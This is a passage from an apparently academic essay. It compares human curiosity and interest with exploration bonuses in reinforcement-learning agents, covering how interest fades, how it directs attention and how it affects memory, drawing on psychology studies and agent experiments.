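In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024) repeated the game on a touchscreen with 102 children around their fourth birthday. They analyzed the 87 who played at least ten turns with every character. This time, they also tested whether the size of the latest error predicted leaving. It didn't, which counts against the unlucky-miss explanation, at least for children.

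The children didn't get significantly better at the game as a group, though some improved. Those who improved were more likely to leave when their progress was low. The results for the others are hard to interpret. Poli and colleagues write in one place that these children were less likely to leave as progress rose, but the reported coefficient and the discussion indicate the opposite. These children were also more likely to stay with familiar characters, the opposite of what would happen if interest faded with familiarity. When the children chose a new character, novelty and expected progress had effects of similar size, multiplying the odds by 1.34 and 1.42, though the estimate for progress was much less certain.

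Other experiments make it doubtful that people always monitor progress. In 2014, Baranes, Oudeyer and Gottlieb let adults choose freely among 64 games of varying difficulty. How much participants said they were improving was unrelated to what they chose next. They tended to move from easier games to harder ones and preferred games they hadn't played. In the monster experiment, people without a goal chose the easiest family most often, although they had the least left to learn from it.

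People may also differ in when they rely on progress. *Autistic traits foster effective curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Koolen and colleagues, 2024) tested 70 people, most of them students, on a version of the hiding game. Those whose parents rated them lower on autistic traits relied on progress mainly at the start of exploration, while those with higher ratings persisted longer, relied on progress later, and performed better. The researchers also asked participants when they had become bored and discarded all later rounds, which meant losing two of the three rounds for 21 people. This made sense in a study of intrinsic motivation, but it also removed the best evidence of what people do after their interest has faded.

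### Interest that grows with knowledge

Individual interest often grows rather than fades. *The Four-Phase Model Of Interest Development* (Hidi and Renninger, 2006) divides this growth into four phases: triggered situational interest, maintained situational interest, emerging individual interest and well-developed individual interest. In the first, something new or relevant catches a person's attention, such as an unfamiliar bird at the window. In the second, repeated contact keeps the interest going, perhaps because a neighbor has put up a feeder. *Interest Development (Four-Phase Model of Interest Development)* (Davis and Francis, 2024) describes the interest as "self-sustained" by the third phase, when the person might buy a field guide without prompting. In the fourth, they are deeply involved and personally committed.

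In a later article with the same main title, Hidi and Renninger (2026) describe fluctuations in interest as normal but give interest a "long-range linear trajectory". In *Interest development* (2017), Rotgans and Schmidt noted that the model still had only limited empirical support. They tested one of its assumptions with 187 primary-school science students and concluded that repeatedly arousing situational interest affects how individual interest grows.

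Studies conflict on whether knowledge itself increases interest. Wade and Kidd (2020), in *Influence of Topic Knowledge on Curiosity*, cite some in which people who knew more about a topic were more interested in it, others in which interest peaked at intermediate knowledge, and a few that found no relationship. They point out that cause and effect are hard to separate, because people learn more about whatever already interests them.

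To avoid this problem, Wade and Kidd invented news stories that nobody could have known beforehand. They played 215 adults the first one to five sentences of several stories. Participants then rated how curious they were about the rest and how much of the story they thought they already knew, and chose whether to hear the ending. Curiosity was highest when people thought they knew an intermediate amount. A one standard deviation increase in curiosity multiplied the odds of continuing by about five. But there was always at least one sentence left, so few people thought they knew nearly all of a story. The fall in curiosity at high levels of knowledge is therefore less certain than the rise at low levels.

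These findings are compatible if they concern different objects of interest. Golman and Loewenstein's *The desire for knowledge and wisdom* treats curiosity as a motive for getting a specific piece of missing information, and someone who gets that piece no longer needs it. But the answer may raise new questions. A birdwatcher who can recognize five species has ten pairs to compare, and once she can recognize twenty, she has 190. Her interest in each comparison may end when she has made it, while her interest in birds keeps growing because she finds new questions faster than she answers old ones.

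"Fades with mastery" therefore describes interest in a particular item or question better than interest in a subject. An agent's bonus for a single corridor or lamp is more like interest in an item, so it is fairer to compare the bonus with that. Even interest in an item only tends to fade, since people reread favorite novels and replay easy games.

### How each bonus declines

A surprise bonus fades only where the world is predictable, as in the familiar corridors of a maze. For the lamp, it fell only to the level of the remaining noise. For the fair coin, it hardly changed, although a person who has worked out that a coin is fair will probably get bored with it. The bonus can also persist in a predictable place if the world model is too simple to learn the pattern.

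An information-gain bonus fades everywhere if the information is about lasting parameters. Suppose exactly one of four equally likely hypotheses about a machine is true. The agent has 2 bits to learn, so the gains it can expect over its whole life can't add up to more than 2 bits, however long it watches. A coin's bias can take any value from 0 to 1, so there is no fixed total, but for the learner in the coin example the expected gain still shrinks, to roughly

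0.72 / n bits

after n tosses, or about 0.0007 bits after 1,000. The bonus fades for static as well as for the mastered corridor, because the agent also runs out of things to learn about the static.

This argument assumes that the parameters are fixed and that the learner treats them as fixed. If the learner's model allows the coin's bias to drift, there is always more to learn, and the bonus levels off above zero. Approximate bonuses can also fail to fade. In the Disagreement method, for example, the predictions of several networks trained on static might continue to differ if each network keeps adjusting to the latest random images.

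Learning progress fades both when the agent has mastered something and when it can't improve, but it may first rise, depending on the shape of the learning curve. *The Curious U* compares two common shapes. If competence c rises quickly at first and then levels off exponentially, the rate of progress is proportional to 1 − c. It is highest at the start and falls from then on. If competence follows an S-shaped curve, the rate of progress is proportional to

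c × (1 − c)

Competence multiplied by one minus competence is 0.09 when competence is 0.1, 0.25 when it is 0.5, and 0.09 again when it is 0.9. An agent whose competence in something grows along an S-shaped curve would therefore be most drawn to it when half competent, much as the information-gap theory predicts for people.

An exponential curve can produce a similar peak if the agent also values learning about things it is likely to meet again. Dubey and Griffiths, whose theory Ten and colleagues review, assume that things someone has met often are more likely to recur. Under that assumption, further learning is most valuable when confidence reaches about 63%. However, an agent rewarded only for being half competent would get stuck at a noisy TV, because its accuracy at predicting a screen that switches randomly between black and white would stay at 50%.

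A novelty bonus depends on how rarely the agent has visited a situation, so it falls with every visit, whether or not the agent has learned anything. Meng and Cui acknowledge that an agent with such a bonus may move on before it has learned properly. They combine novelty with prediction error so that the agent still gets some bonus for a familiar situation it predicts poorly.

In all these cases, an agent that doesn't plan may keep returning after its bonus has run out, as it might to the far side of the mug, until its value estimate falls. Suppose the estimate for a place is 1, the bonus there has just dropped to zero, and each visit moves the estimate a tenth of the way toward the latest reward. After 22 visits without a bonus, the estimate is still about 0.1. A person who has just learned which planet is hottest loses interest in the question after far fewer repetitions of the answer.

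### Forgetting and new goals

A bonus can return when an agent forgets what it learned. When a neural network learns about a second corridor, it may overwrite some of what it learned about the first. Suppose its error in the first corridor started at 0.8, fell to 0.1 with practice, and rose to 0.6 after the agent left. When the agent returns, a surprise bonus will be 0.6. If the error then falls back to 0.1, a learning-progress bonus will total 0.5 for relearning what the agent once knew. An ideal Bayesian learner never forgets, so its information gain doesn't return in this way, but a network that approximates one can forget.

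An agent with a poor memory could alternate between two corridors indefinitely, relearning one while forgetting the other, and receive a bonus each time. People also regain interest in things they have forgotten, such as the plot of a detective novel, but they can know that they have forgotten the ending and pick up the book for that reason. A simple agent has to go back to a corridor to detect that the bonus has returned, and its low value estimate for the corridor makes that unlikely.

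A birdwatcher's interest grows, which requires more than revived interest in old items. An agent would need a supply of new questions, and agents that set their own goals come closest to having one. Suppose a robot has five different blocks and receives a learning-progress bonus for each goal it practices. After learning to pick up blocks, it could invent goals for stacking them. If order matters, there are 20 ways to stack two of the blocks and 60 ways to stack three. The bonus for each stack would fade as the robot mastered it, but every skill would make more goals possible, so the robot might spend months on blocks.

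Three of the seven theories reviewed in *The Curious U* ask how an ideal learner should divide its time among a fixed set of tasks, so they leave out the invention of new ones. Suppose an agent's knowledge is valued by its average competence, which is 0.9 on each of four equally likely tasks. If it invents a fifth task that it can't do yet, the average falls to 0.72. An agent that only maximized its immediate average would therefore never invent anything difficult. An agent rewarded for progress could earn reward by doing so, since its competence on the new task could rise from 0 to as much as 1.

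Inventing goals would imitate the growth of an interest but not necessarily the attachment to a subject. The robot would switch from stacking to drawing if drawing offered slightly faster progress, whereas a devoted birdwatcher wouldn't take up stamps just because she could learn about them faster. To stay with a subject as she does, the robot would need something lasting, such as a habit of creating new goals by modifying those it has already mastered. The bonus would then motivate the robot to practice each goal, and the goal generator would determine which subject it returned to.

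### An agent that has stopped learning

Developers often freeze an agent's weights after training, so it stops learning. They usually also stop computing the bonus, since its purpose was to guide learning. The trained policy may still explore, because exploring earned reward during training.

During training, every red box contained a new pattern, so Schmidhuber's agent learned to open the next unopened one. Suppose its developers freeze it and put it in a house where all the red boxes contain the same pattern. An agent that was still learning would stop earning a bonus after a few boxes and eventually leave them alone. The frozen agent could open the thousandth box as readily as the first, because nothing it found would change its policy.

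A frozen agent with short-term memory can still seem to lose interest within an episode, because it may have learned in training to skip boxes it has already opened in that episode. This behavior can persist after the bonus that trained it is removed. But if the program clears the memory between episodes, the agent will start again with the same boxes in the next one.

Continuing to compute the bonus wouldn't help if the world model were also frozen. In a repeatable situation, a prediction error of 0.8 would still be 0.8 on the hundredth visit. The one-update measure of learning progress would be zero for mastered and unfamiliar things alike, because observations wouldn't change the model. An agent that planned with frozen beliefs might look at the far side of the mug expecting to gain 3 bits, then expect to gain the same 3 bits again.

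How much a frozen agent explores also depends on when the developers freeze it. An agent frozen early in training may explore forever, while one frozen after the bonuses have run out and the task reward has taken over may hardly explore at all.

Human learning can't simply be turned off, but brain damage can have a partly similar effect. Henry Molaison lost the ability to form most new lasting memories after an operation in 1953. Scoville and Milner reported that he would do the same jigsaw puzzles day after day and reread the same magazines without finding them familiar. It seems implausible that he was never interested in them. His case suggests that the fading of interest over repeated encounters depends on memory, and that momentary interest can occur without it. But a frozen agent usually lacks the bonus as well as the learning, so its continued exploration isn't evidence of momentary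 interest.

### How far each bonus fills the role

In agents that are still learning, a surprise bonus partly reproduces the way human interest fades with mastery. The bonus shrinks as an agent becomes familiar with something predictable, but it doesn't shrink for something random, even after the agent has learned all it can about it.

A bonus for information gained about lasting parameters fills this part of interest's role for particular items, because the bonus shrinks as the agent runs out of things to learn. An agent given a constant reward for visiting a corridor would have no reason to leave after learning it, so the loss of interest does depend on the bonus. This conclusion is provisional because it rests mainly on the formula, not on experiments comparing how agents lose interest.

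A learning-progress bonus also provisionally fills this role for particular items, if the designer uses a measure of progress that ignores noise. Some direct human evidence supports it, since students in Poli and colleagues' study tended to move on as their progress fell. But the bonus drops on a temporary plateau as well as after mastery, so the decline alone doesn't show that the agent has finished learning.

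None of the three bonuses reproduces interest that grows as one learns more about a subject. If an agent that invents its own goals did show such growth, much of it would be due to the goal generator. If an agent has stopped learning, nothing in it plays the role of interest that fades across episodes, whichever bonus its developers used to train it.

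## Directing attention

Someone absorbed in a book keeps their eyes on the page and may not hear the phone ring. Keeping their eyes on the page is overt attention, which means pointing the eyes, head or body at something. Missing the phone is an effect of internal attention, which selects among things that already reach the senses. Interest seems to affect both kinds of attention, but an exploration bonus mainly affects overt attention.

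### Where infants and adults look

Researchers often use looking as a sign of interest, an assumption *Feedback beyond accuracy* calls "like more, look more". Looking is an especially useful measure with infants, who can't rate anything. Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012), in *The Goldilocks Effect*, showed 42 infants aged seven to eight months a series of patterned boxes on a screen. Each box opened every two seconds to reveal either a toy or nothing. The first opening always revealed the toy, and after that the chance of seeing it ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the box. The display continued until the infant looked away for one second. In another experiment, 30 infants watched three boxes at once, with a toy popping out of one box at a time.

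For each event, the researchers calculated how surprised an ideal learner would be if it began with a uniform prior, like the one that watched the lamp and the coin. After the toy has appeared ten times in a row, this learner assigns a probability of 11/12 to another appearance. Another appearance would then have a surprise of 0.13 bits, and an empty box 3.6 bits. Infants were more likely to look away when an event was either very predictable or very surprising. In the first experiment, they were least likely to look away when the surprise was about 1.25 bits.

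The effect was small in the first experiment. An increase of one standard deviation in squared surprise, which is high for events much more or less surprising than average, multiplied the chance of looking away by 1.05 (p = .049). In the second experiment the figure was 1.31, or 1.43 if the ideal learner also accounted for which toy had just appeared. The researchers discarded more than a fifth of the trials in each experiment because the eye tracker lost track of the infant's eyes, and their analysis didn't allow for differences between infants. The preference extends beyond infants. *Attention Shifts to More Complex Structures With Experience* cites evidence that children are least likely to turn away from information of medium complexity and that adults favor images of medium complexity.

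A surprise bonus can explain why infants looked away from predictable events but not why they looked away from very surprising ones. Information gain has the same problem. After the toy has appeared ten times, an empty box would give the ideal learner about 0.55 bits of information about how often the toy appears, and another appearance only 0.005. Kidd and colleagues suggest that a very surprising event may indicate that a sequence is unlearnable. Altmann (2024) mentions a related proposal, that infants look where they are making progress in learning. That would fit the results, but the experiments measured surprise, not progress.

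With adults, researchers can compare gaze with reported curiosity. In *Eye movements reveal epistemic curiosity in human observers*, Baranes, Oudeyer and Gottlieb (2015) tracked the eyes of 20 people who read trivia questions and rated their curiosity from 1 to 5. An empty box then showed for 1.5 seconds where the answer would appear. People looked at the box sooner when they were very curious, whether or not they were confident they knew the answer. Curiosity had no significant effect on the number, size or speed of their eye movements, so people weren't simply more alert when they were curious. A program trained on data from 19 participants could tell high curiosity from low in the remaining one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

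An agent that planned to gain information would also look at the box, but it would have no reason to look before the answer appeared. The answer appeared at the same moment wherever people were looking, and it stayed on the screen for 1.5 seconds. People's early glances suggest that curiosity draws the eyes to a place even before there is anything to learn there.

Some attention may not depend on reward. *Intrinsic motivation, curiosity, and learning* (Oudeyer, Gottlieb and Lopes, 2016) describes an experiment in which monkeys saw unfamiliar patterns that signalled whether juice was coming. When a new pattern meant no juice, the monkeys soon stopped licking in anticipation. But the pattern kept attracting their eyes for dozens more presentations, and it kept producing a stronger visual response in the parietal lobe, which helps direct attention. Oudeyer and colleagues conclude that novelty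 attracts attention through mechanisms independent of reward. The experiment rules out juice as the explanation, but the brain might reward novelty internally, much as a bonus would. The stronger visual response is harder for a bonus to reproduce, because a bonus doesn't make an agent's camera or visual network respond more strongly to anything.

### Does interest narrow attention or free it?

One way to measure internal attention is to give people a second task, such as having them read a story and press a key whenever they hear a tone. If the story takes up most of their attention, they should respond slowly to the tone. Interesting stories should therefore slow responses if interest narrows attention, but speed them up if interest makes a story easier to follow and leaves people with attention to spare.

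The results favor the second possibility, at least for reading. *The effects of text-based interest on attention and recall* (McDaniel, Finstad and colleagues) found that more interesting stories took less attention to understand than less interesting ones. But stories that people find interesting may also be better written or have simpler plots, which would make them easier to follow regardless of interest.

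Response times to a second task are also hard to interpret. Conard, in a study of interruptions and interest, contrasts theories in which all tasks compete for one central resource with theories in which different mental components have their own capacities. If the second kind is right, someone could be fully absorbed in a story and still respond quickly to a tone, because responding to the tone would use a different component. A slow response is ambiguous too, because the reader might have no attention left or might have plenty and not care about the tone.

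Interest can narrow attention and free mental capacity at the same time. A reader might find a gripping story easy to follow and use the spare capacity to imagine its scenes, without noticing their phone. Interest can also distract people from what they are supposed to learn, as when an entertaining digression takes time away from a passage's main point.

Strong individual interests don't always make related things more distracting. *A few of my favorite things* had participants sort words into two categories while pictures related to their own interests appeared as distractors. A Harry Potter fan might see wands and school logos. The researchers expected that these pictures might be more distracting for autistic people, whose interests are often intense, but found no sign that the pictures drew extra attention. The study concerns lasting interests, so it is only indirect evidence about the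 passing state of interest. Overall, the evidence that interest directs the eyes is better than the evidence about internal attention.

### A screen with two panels

Suppose a screen has two panels. The left one shows patterns that follow a rule the agent has partly learned, and the right one shows dots the agent already knows are random. The table gives the bonus each panel would produce at the next step, in bits. Information gain equals surprise for the left panel because nothing about it is random. Learning progress is the recent fall in surprise.

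| Panel | Surprise | Information gain | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left (learnable) | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Right (random) | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The first agent sees the screen through a small window that covers one panel at a time, and it can only move the window left or right. With a surprise bonus, it receives 10 for looking right and 4 for looking left, so it learns to look right. With either of the other bonuses, it learns to look left. Once it has mastered the left panel, that panel's bonus falls to zero and the agent has no reason to prefer either side.

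The second agent has the same actions but always sees both panels, so moving the window doesn't change what it sees. Whatever it does, its surprise bonus is 14 at every step, its information gain is 4 and its learning progress is 1. Because every action brings the same reward, the agent can't learn from the bonus which action to prefer, although its world model will still learn the left panel. The bonus is also a single number, so the agent can't tell from the 14 that 10 came from the dots.

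If the second agent could walk away, a surprise bonus might teach it to stay in front of the screen. But the bonus wouldn't make one panel stand out from the other. Nagel points to a similar difference between board games and the natural world. A chess program sees the whole board, while an animal sees only part of its surroundings and can control which part.

A designer could let the second agent choose which panel to process in detail. That choice would be an action, so the bonus could train it just as it trained the first agent to move the window. Alternatively, the designer could calculate a separate bonus for each panel and use it to brighten that panel. This would amplify whatever produced the bonus, but through an extra mechanism rather than through the bonus's role as a reward.

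### Agents that control their gaze

In experiments with movable cameras, bonuses affect where agents look. *Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents* (Haber, Mrowca and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent in a simulated room of 10 by 10 meters. The agent could turn, move, and push any object in view and within two meters. Its world model predicted from the images which action the agent had taken, and a second network predicted the size of the world model's future errors. The agent favored actions with high predicted errors, so in effect it planned to obtain a surprise bonus.

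At first, the agent mostly moved around because it had not yet learned to predict the effects of its own movement. Once it had, it turned to the objects, which were harder to predict. It had an object in view and within reach in 61.1% of frames, compared with 0.4% for an agent acting at random. When the room contained two objects and the agent predicted errors 40 steps ahead, it also learned to bring them close together.

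The agent didn't need learned visual features for this behavior. When the researchers froze the image-processing part of the world model at random values, the agent still had an object in view and within reach 47.9% of the time. Choosing actions for their predicted errors seems to have been enough to direct the agent toward objects.

This agent's room contained nothing like a television showing static, but Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020), in *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity*, later gave another agent a choice between learnable and random things to watch. The new agent stood in the middle of a room and could only stay still or turn left or right by various amounts. Each quarter of the room contained one kind of object, and the agent could see at most one kind at a time. Some balls stayed still, some moved back and forth, and some moved at random. Others behaved more like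 animals, for example by chasing each other or playing peekaboo.

Their learning-progress bonus, called γ-Progress, is

bonus = error of an older model − error of the current model

The older model is a running average of past versions. At each update, its parameters become 99.95% of their previous values plus 0.05% of the current model's. This averages out some of the noise without storing many old models. Another agent used the one-update measure of learning progress.

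The researchers tested eight animal-like behaviors in two rooms. In each room, a ball in one quarter showed one of these behaviors. The other three quarters of the first room contained a still ball, a ball moving back and forth, and a ball moving randomly. In the second room, all three contained randomly moving balls. The table shows how often each agent had no clear preference in the first room and how often it fixated on the randomly moving balls in the second. The last column shows how well the agent's world model performed in the second room, where 1 is the performance of an agent that turned at random.

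| Bonus | What it resembles | No clear preference | Fixated on noise | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | Surprise | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0.59 |
| Disagreement | Information gain | 0 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 0.76 |
| Random Network Distillation | Novelty | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 0.85 |
| Progress since the last update | Learning progress | 7 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2.46 |
| γ-Progress | Learning progress | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 13.79 |

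With γ-Progress, the agent preferred the animal-like balls early on, until it could predict them. The one-update version rarely had a clear preference, because the two models it compared were too similar. Disagreement did worse than in the MountainCar test, perhaps because its three networks never converged on the same prediction for the random balls. Kim and colleagues' performance graphs show only the best five of ten runs, so the exact figures may be too favorable. But the agents had the same choices of where to look, and changing only the bonus changed where they looked.

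Twelve adults who watched small robots perform similar movements also preferred the animal-like ones, and their pattern of attention resembled that of the γ-Progress agent. Kim and colleagues consider this pilot study too limited to show which bonus best describes people.

The agent selected little from what it saw. A built-in encoder replaced the camera image with a list of the positions of the objects in view, so the agent never had to separate a ball from its background. The researchers also told the world model which balls affected each other. An earlier version that modeled all the balls together didn't work, probably because it picked up coincidences between unrelated movements. Internal attention helps people ignore such coincidences, but the researchers did this for the agent in advance.

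### Learned features that leave things out

The Intrinsic Curiosity Module's learned features select some parts of an image over others. If a robot pushes a cup while leaves rustle outside the window, the features tend to encode the cup but not the leaves, so the leaves contribute little to the bonus.

But the bonus comes after the selection. The network learns to ignore the leaves because they don't help it infer actions, and it would learn this from the same images even if β were zero. The bonus can affect the features indirectly, by changing which images the agent collects. In Haber and colleagues' experiment, the agent that sought prediction errors saw more of the objects than the agent that acted at random. As a result, a simple classifier could identify 16 shapes with 28.5% accuracy using the first agent's features, compared with 12.3% using the second's.

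This selection also follows a different rule from human interest, since people watch storms and football matches that they can't influence. The features may fail to remove noise. Haber and colleagues give the example of an agent pressing an object into the ground. The object doesn't move however hard the agent presses, so the agent can't tell from the images how much force it used, and the error never disappears. They tested a surprise bonus based on learned features of this kind and weren't sure it fully solved the noise problem.

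### Attention weights trained by a bonus

Many neural networks contain attention layers, which combine parts of an input in changing proportions. With two panels, a simple version would be

summary = w × left panel + (1 − w) × right panel

The network calculates a new w for each image, and the rest of the policy uses the summary to choose an action. Training changes how the network calculates w. This is the best argument that a bonus directs internal attention, because a larger w amplifies the left panel.

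Suppose the left panel now shows an arrow pointing to a door that leads to a room full of things to learn. An agent that follows the arrow receives more information-gain bonus than one that ignores it, so training might raise w from 0.5 to 0.9. Without the bonus or any other reward, training wouldn't raise w. The bonus therefore causes the selection, even though the attention layer carries it out.

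But the agent has already learned everything about the arrow, which produces no bonus itself. Training raises the weight of whatever helps the agent obtain future bonuses, which may not be what currently produces them. If the right panel showed a fascinating pattern that was irrelevant to the agent's next action, training the policy would not teach the network to attend to it, whereas a person might stare at the pattern and miss the arrow.

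In some agents, the network that chooses actions also estimates future reward, and training that estimate can change the weights too. That training would favor whatever predicts a bonus, so the arrow would still matter more than the pattern. If the designer removed the bonus and stopped training, the weights would stay as they were, whereas the boy's attention returns to the corridor soon after he solves his puzzle.

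### Eyes and inner selection

When an agent can control its gaze, all three bonuses partly fill the role of directing overt attention. Surprise draws the agent to unfamiliar things but also to noise. Information gain would favor the learnable panel if the agent could calculate it exactly, but agents using Disagreement, which only approximates it, fixated on random movement in most of Kim and colleagues' tests. Learning progress comes closest, particularly in the γ-Progress version, but still falls short because people also look at what matters to them, and a question can lead them to look at an empty box.

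A component other than the bonus, such as a feature network trained to infer actions or an encoder supplied by the designers, usually directs an agent's internal attention. A bonus can partly do this by training attention weights, but only to the extent that what they select helps the agent choose actions that bring more bonus. Interest may also make a story less demanding to understand, as McDaniel and colleagues suggest. None of the three bonuses has a comparable effect, because receiving a bonus doesn't reduce the processing an agent needs to interpret what it sees.

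## Strengthening memory

Someone who was absorbed in a book yesterday can usually tell a friend about it today. Attention explains part of this, because people remember little of what they never noticed. But interest may also affect how firmly the brain stores what it takes in, which would be a separate function for an exploration bonus to reproduce.

### Remembering the answer

Most of the evidence comes from trivia questions. Participants rate their curiosity about each question, see the answer, and later take a surprise memory test. Kang, Hsu and colleagues ran an early version in *The Wick in the Candle of Learning* (2009) with 16 students, 12 of whom returned for the memory test 11 to 16 days later. For questions they had first guessed wrong, the students recalled more answers when they had been most curious than when they had been least curious. The difference was large, about 1.1 standard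 deviations, but the estimate is rough with only 12 people.

*States of Curiosity Modulate Hippocampus-Dependent Learning via the Dopaminergic Circuit* (Gruber, Gelman and Ranganath, 2014) also tested memory for something unrelated to the questions. Each participant saw 112 questions, half of which had made them curious. During the 14-second wait for each answer, a photograph of a stranger's face appeared. One group of 19 people did this in a brain scanner and took the memory tests about an hour later. Another group of 28 took the tests the next day. The scores for faces are the percentage of previously shown faces that people recognized minus the percentage of new faces they mistakenly said they had seen.

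| Measure | High curiosity | Low curiosity |
|---|---|---|
| Answers recalled after about an hour | 70.6% | 54.1% |
| Answers recalled the next day | 45.9% | 28.1% |
| Faces recognized after about an hour | 42.4% | 38.2% |
| Faces recognized the next day | 39.6% | 38.0% |
| Faces recognized confidently the next day | 35.2% | 31.2% |

Curiosity raised recall of answers by 16.5 percentage points after an hour and 17.8 points after a day. Because the gap hardly widened, stronger initial learning could explain it as easily as slower forgetting.

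The newest study, *Curiosity in younger and older adults* (Hirsch, Fisher and Cyr, 2026), is the least favorable. In it, 160 people rated their curiosity before each of 70 answers and their satisfaction after it, then took a memory test a week later. Each extra point of satisfaction on a ten-point scale multiplied the odds of recalling the answer by 1.19, while an extra point of curiosity had no significant effect (odds ratio 0.99). But the analysis held satisfaction and confidence constant, and curiosity may help people remember an answer by making it more satisfying. An earlier study of 1,495 people, which Hirsch and colleagues cite, found that interest in the answer accounted for most, but not all, of the benefit of initial interest.

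An agent usually receives its exploration bonus with the observation, much as people feel satisfaction when they get information. Its value estimate predicts the bonus in advance, as curiosity anticipates satisfaction. If satisfaction is what helps people remember, we should compare it with the bonus.

Other recent studies found a clear benefit from curiosity. In *Curiosity and surprise differentially affect memory depending on age* (2025), Sobczak, Steiger and colleagues tested 54 people in one experiment and 81 in another, both after a one-day delay. In the second experiment, curiosity raised recall by 16 percentage points among younger adults and by 23 among older ones. These participants also rated how much each answer surprised them. Surprise had no overall effect on recall, but among the younger adults it improved recall when they hadn't been curious and reduced it when they had. In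 *Hippocampal convergence during anticipatory midbrain activation promotes subsequent memory formation* (2022), 23 people recalled 63% of the answers they had been more curious about and 40% of the others.

None of these experiments assigned people to be curious. A football fan may be curious about football questions and also find the answers easy to remember, because she already knows the teams. The 2022 study accounted for people's estimates of how likely they were to know each answer, which partly addresses this problem. Memory for unrelated material is a cleaner test, because knowing about football doesn't make a stranger's face easier to remember.

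### Remembering what else was there

The benefit for faces in the 2014 study was only about four points after an hour. Gruber and colleagues used a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction. With a two-sided test, the result would have missed the usual threshold for significance. The next day, the benefit was significant only for faces that people recognized confidently.

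Sobczak and colleagues used nearly the same procedure and found no benefit for faces in either experiment. When they counted every recognized face, the data were four to five times as likely if curiosity had no effect as if it had one.

Curiosity can even make memory for unrelated material worse. *States of epistemic curiosity interfere with memory for incidental scholastic facts* (Keller, Salvi and colleagues, 2024) paired trivia questions with unrelated school facts about science, history or English. Depending on the version of the experiment, the 239 participants saw each fact right after rating their curiosity, four seconds later, or after the answer to the trivia question. In all three versions, they scored about four or five percentage points lower on facts that accompanied the more intriguing questions. Keller and colleagues, who include Gruber, suggest that the question and the fact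 competed for the same mental resources, and that a face would compete less. They tested memory immediately, so they might have missed a benefit that takes time to develop.

*Temporal proximity to the elicitation of curiosity is key for enhancing memory* (2021) found a benefit for faces, but it depended on how soon the face followed the question. In *Age-Related Changes in Curiosity* (2025), curiosity slightly helped people remember which photograph's story they had learned, but it didn't help them recognize pairs of photographs they had seen.

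People remember what they were curious about better than what they weren't, but it is doubtful that curiosity improves memory for everything nearby. An agent could therefore fill this role without that wider effect, but it would need to remember an interesting discovery better than a dull one it had met equally often.

### Dopamine and the hippocampus

Gruber and colleagues propose a mechanism that starts before the answer arrives. An intriguing question activates midbrain cells that release dopamine in the hippocampus, which people need to form new memories of facts and events. There the dopamine helps neurons make the proteins required for a lasting strengthening of their connections. People might better remember anything they see while the dopamine is present, including a stranger's face.

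The scans partly support this. Activity in the midbrain and the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward, rose with curiosity when the question appeared, but not when the answer did. When people were curious about a question, greater activity in the nucleus accumbens and the right hippocampus while they waited for the answer predicted that they would later recall it.

The link to memory for faces is less secure. Across the whole group, midbrain activity before a face appeared didn't predict whether people would recognize it. But in some people it predicted this better when they were curious than when they weren't, and the larger that difference, the more curiosity improved their memory for faces. The correlation was 0.62 in the left midbrain, but a rank correlation, which extreme values affect less, was only 0.38 (p = .052). For only the faces people saw while curious, the rank correlation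 was 0.59 (p = .004). Gruber and colleagues also acknowledge that scanners measure blood oxygen, not dopamine.

Results from other scans are less consistent. Kang and colleagues found activity related to curiosity in the caudate, another reward region, but not in the nucleus accumbens. *Neural responses to state curiosity in young children* (2026) found no difference in nucleus accumbens or hippocampus activity between high and low curiosity during learning. *How Curiosity Enhances Hippocampus-Dependent Memory* (2019) includes attention as well as dopamine in its account, so this circuit may explain only part of the effect.

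If the proposal is right, the brain uses a signal involved in reward to select which memories to strengthen. In most artificial agents, reward and memory storage are more separate.

### Two drawers

Kang and colleagues suggest thinking of curiosity as the psychological counterpart of a novelty bonus. If so, we might expect a bonus to improve an agent's memory.

Suppose a robot opens two drawers once each. Its world model predicts a brightness of 0.5 inside both. The actual brightness is 0.9 in the left drawer and 0.6 in the right, so the errors are 0.4 and 0.1. If each prediction moves a tenth of the way toward the observed value, the predictions become 0.54 and 0.51. If the bonus is the squared error, the robot receives 0.16 for the left drawer and 0.01 for the right.

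The prediction error caused the robot both to learn more from the left drawer and to receive a larger bonus for it. The bonus didn't cause the learning, so the new predictions would still be 0.54 and 0.51 if the designer multiplied the bonus by 100, set it to zero or swapped the two amounts.

Animals also learn more when something violates their expectations. Oudeyer and colleagues describe an experiment in which monkeys learned to associate a signal with a reward only if they weren't already expecting the reward. So a link between surprise and learning isn't evidence that a feeling or a bonus strengthened the memory, in monkeys or in robots.

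Meng and Cui's agent shows how the bonus and the learning can come apart. Its world model trains on squared prediction errors, and part of its bonus uses the same errors in the form

bonus = log(1 + squared error / average squared error)

where the average is a running one. A squared error of 0.2 produces a bonus of about 0.69 when the average is also 0.2. Once the average has fallen to 0.05, the same error produces a bonus of about 1.61. The bonus has more than doubled, but the error that trains the world model is the same.

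If the policy and the world model share part of a network, however, training the policy on the bonus also changes weights that the world model uses. Some world models also learn to predict reward, so they may store how much bonus a drawer produced. Neither arrangement specifically helps the robot remember what was in the drawer.

The bonus does strengthen the robot's tendency to open the left drawer again. If its value estimates start at zero and move a tenth of the way toward each bonus, the estimate rises by 0.016 for the left drawer and 0.001 for the right. This is a kind of memory, but for what to do rather than for what the robot found. People can also have one kind without the other. Henry Molaison had lost the kind of memory that the trivia experiments tested, but he still got better at tracing a star in a mirror over several days, although he didn't remember having done it before.

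### More visits

A bonus can improve the world model indirectly, because an agent that returns to a place collects more data about it. Suppose the bonus leads the robot to open the left drawer nine times and the right one once. If each opening removes a tenth of the model's remaining error about that drawer, the error falls to 39% of its original size for the left drawer and 90% for the right. Without a preference, the robot would have opened each drawer five times, and both errors would have fallen to 59%.

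Haber and colleagues observed this in a simulated room, where the agent that sought prediction errors saw more of the objects and learned features that were more useful for identifying them. The bonus caused this improvement, though indirectly, through the policy. The same effect on the policy can also harm memory, because an agent rewarded for surprise that gets stuck in front of static collects thousands of observations but retains little that is useful.

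More visits can't easily explain the human results, because Gruber and colleagues showed each answer only once and didn't let people go back to the ones they liked. Participants might have silently repeated an interesting answer to themselves, which would be closer to what engineers call replay.

### Replaying what was surprising

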